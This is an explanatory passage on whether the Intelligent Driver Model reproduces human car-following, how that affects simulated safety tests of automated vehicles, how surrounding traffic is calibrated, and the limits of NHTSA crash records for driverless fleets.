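Even in ordinary driving, the IDM leaves out part of what people do. In *Does the Intelligent Driver Model Adequately Represent Human Drivers?* (2023), Mu, Jahedinia and Park fitted the model to 20 human drivers following other vehicles on the US-101 freeway in California by minimising errors in speed and time headway. They then compared the drivers with the fitted IDM and with a simple model of adaptive cruise control.

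| Follower | Average speed (m/s) | Average gap (m) | Standard deviation of acceleration (m/s²) | Fuel (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 12.95 | 22.4 | 1.07 | 64.9 |
| Fitted IDM | 12.91 | 21.7 | 0.49 | 45.4 |
| Cruise-control model | 12.96 | 20.1 | 0.55 | 48.6 |

The IDM matched human drivers' speeds and gaps, but its acceleration varied less than half as much as theirs. Mu and colleagues conclude that the model is unsuitable for representing human drivers in tests of mixed traffic. They attribute the problem to its constant time gap T, since people's headways keep fluctuating. Letting T vary at random brought the model much closer to the drivers' behavior.

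Some of the difference may be measurement error. The recordings come from the noisy NGSIM data, and although Mu and colleagues smoothed the speeds, any remaining noise would look like rough driving. They also treat a human model's worse performance than cruise control as a sign that the model is good. This assumes the advantage of automation that such simulations are supposed to measure, and the tests of commercial systems give little reason to assume it.

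Stern and Shang (2021), in *Modeling stochastic human-driver car following behavior in oscillatory traffic conditions*, add evidence that does not depend on NGSIM. They used experiments in which 20 people driving around a ring track produced stop-and-go waves without a bottleneck. They fitted the IDM to each driver and simulated the ring with small random changes in speed. They also had to run the IDM with more noise to disturb the traffic enough. The fitted maximum acceleration ranged up to 14 m/s², which is more than the acceleration due to gravity. A high maximum acceleration makes the IDM damp waves, so a poorly determined parameter may have made the simulated drivers' speeds steadier than those of the real drivers.

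When AV developers use IDM cars as the surrounding traffic in their tests, the results can be biased in either direction. An AV behind a smooth IDM leader meets fewer sudden slowdowns than it would on a road, so the test underestimates its risk. An IDM car behind the AV brakes in time even if the AV stops without good reason, so the test also misses cases where a human driver would hit the AV from behind. But if a study uses plain IDM cars as the human baseline, that baseline has almost no crashes, so real AVs could look worse than human drivers.

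### Calibrating the surrounding traffic

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation*, try to make the simulated traffic around an automated vehicle more realistic. They cite research in which a 20% error in reproducing interactions between vehicles led to an error of up to 135% in the safety evaluation, while a similar error changed estimated emissions by up to 15%. They also cite Waymo's report that simulation accounts for 99% of the miles in its evaluations.

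The method first adjusts the number of vehicles entering the road until the AV's average speed and the traffic density match the recording. It then adjusts the drivers' behaviour to match the average headway of surrounding vehicles, the gaps at lane changes and the number of cut-ins in front of the AV. To save time, it tests a few well-chosen combinations to find which parameters matter most, then tunes only those with a genetic algorithm.

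The study reports 83.5% more accurate interactions and 76.8% more efficient calibration, compared with no calibration and with a method that fits only the traffic flow. Combined accuracy at the vehicle and traffic levels improved by 51.9%. The surrounding drivers follow models other than the IDM, but the method does not depend on a particular model.

Matching both individual driving and the surrounding traffic is an improvement, because a vehicle that follows realistically can still meet too few cut-ins if the traffic around it is wrong. It does not solve the problem of rare crashes. The data cover half an hour of one AV's driving on expressways in Changchun, China, and the accuracy measures are largely the same quantities that the method tuned. Two simulations can have the same average headway even if one has many more drivers following at half a second. A safety test would have to match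 the shortest headways and the hardest braking, and half an hour of data contains very few of either.

### Crash records of driverless fleets

Crash records provide a direct count of collisions, without a car-following model. Since 2021, NHTSA has collected manufacturers' and operators' reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, with separate data for driverless systems and driver assistance. The reports do not include the distance each fleet drove, so calculating a crash rate also requires mileage from the operators.

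Comparing rates of rare crashes takes a lot of driving. If human drivers had one crash of a given severity per million kilometres, an automated fleet would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without such a crash to show a lower rate with 95% confidence, or about 6.3 million if it had two. The comparison also has to use the same roads and the same definition of a crash. An operator may report every light contact, whereas many drivers never report theirs to the police.

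Collisions in which a person rear-ends an AV are the most relevant to car following, but they are hard to interpret. The person may have followed too closely, or the AV may have braked when no driver would have expected it. Legal fault does not settle this, because the AV's own gap and reaction time affect how hard it has to brake. If an AV is travelling at 20 m/s, 39.7 m behind a car at the same speed, and that car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the AV can stop by braking at 3.7 m/s² if it reacts after 0.5 seconds. If it reacts after 1.5 seconds, it needs 5.8 m/s², and the driver behind it has to respond to a much harder stop. A fair test would compare how often people run into AVs and into human-driven cars per kilometre in similar traffic, and how hard the struck vehicles were braking.

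A fleet's crash record also omits crashes that its vehicles influenced without being involved. If an AV amplifies a slowdown and two human-driven cars collide ten vehicles further back, the operator would not report that crash. Detecting this effect would require comparing crash rates on whole roads before and after the share of AVs changed.
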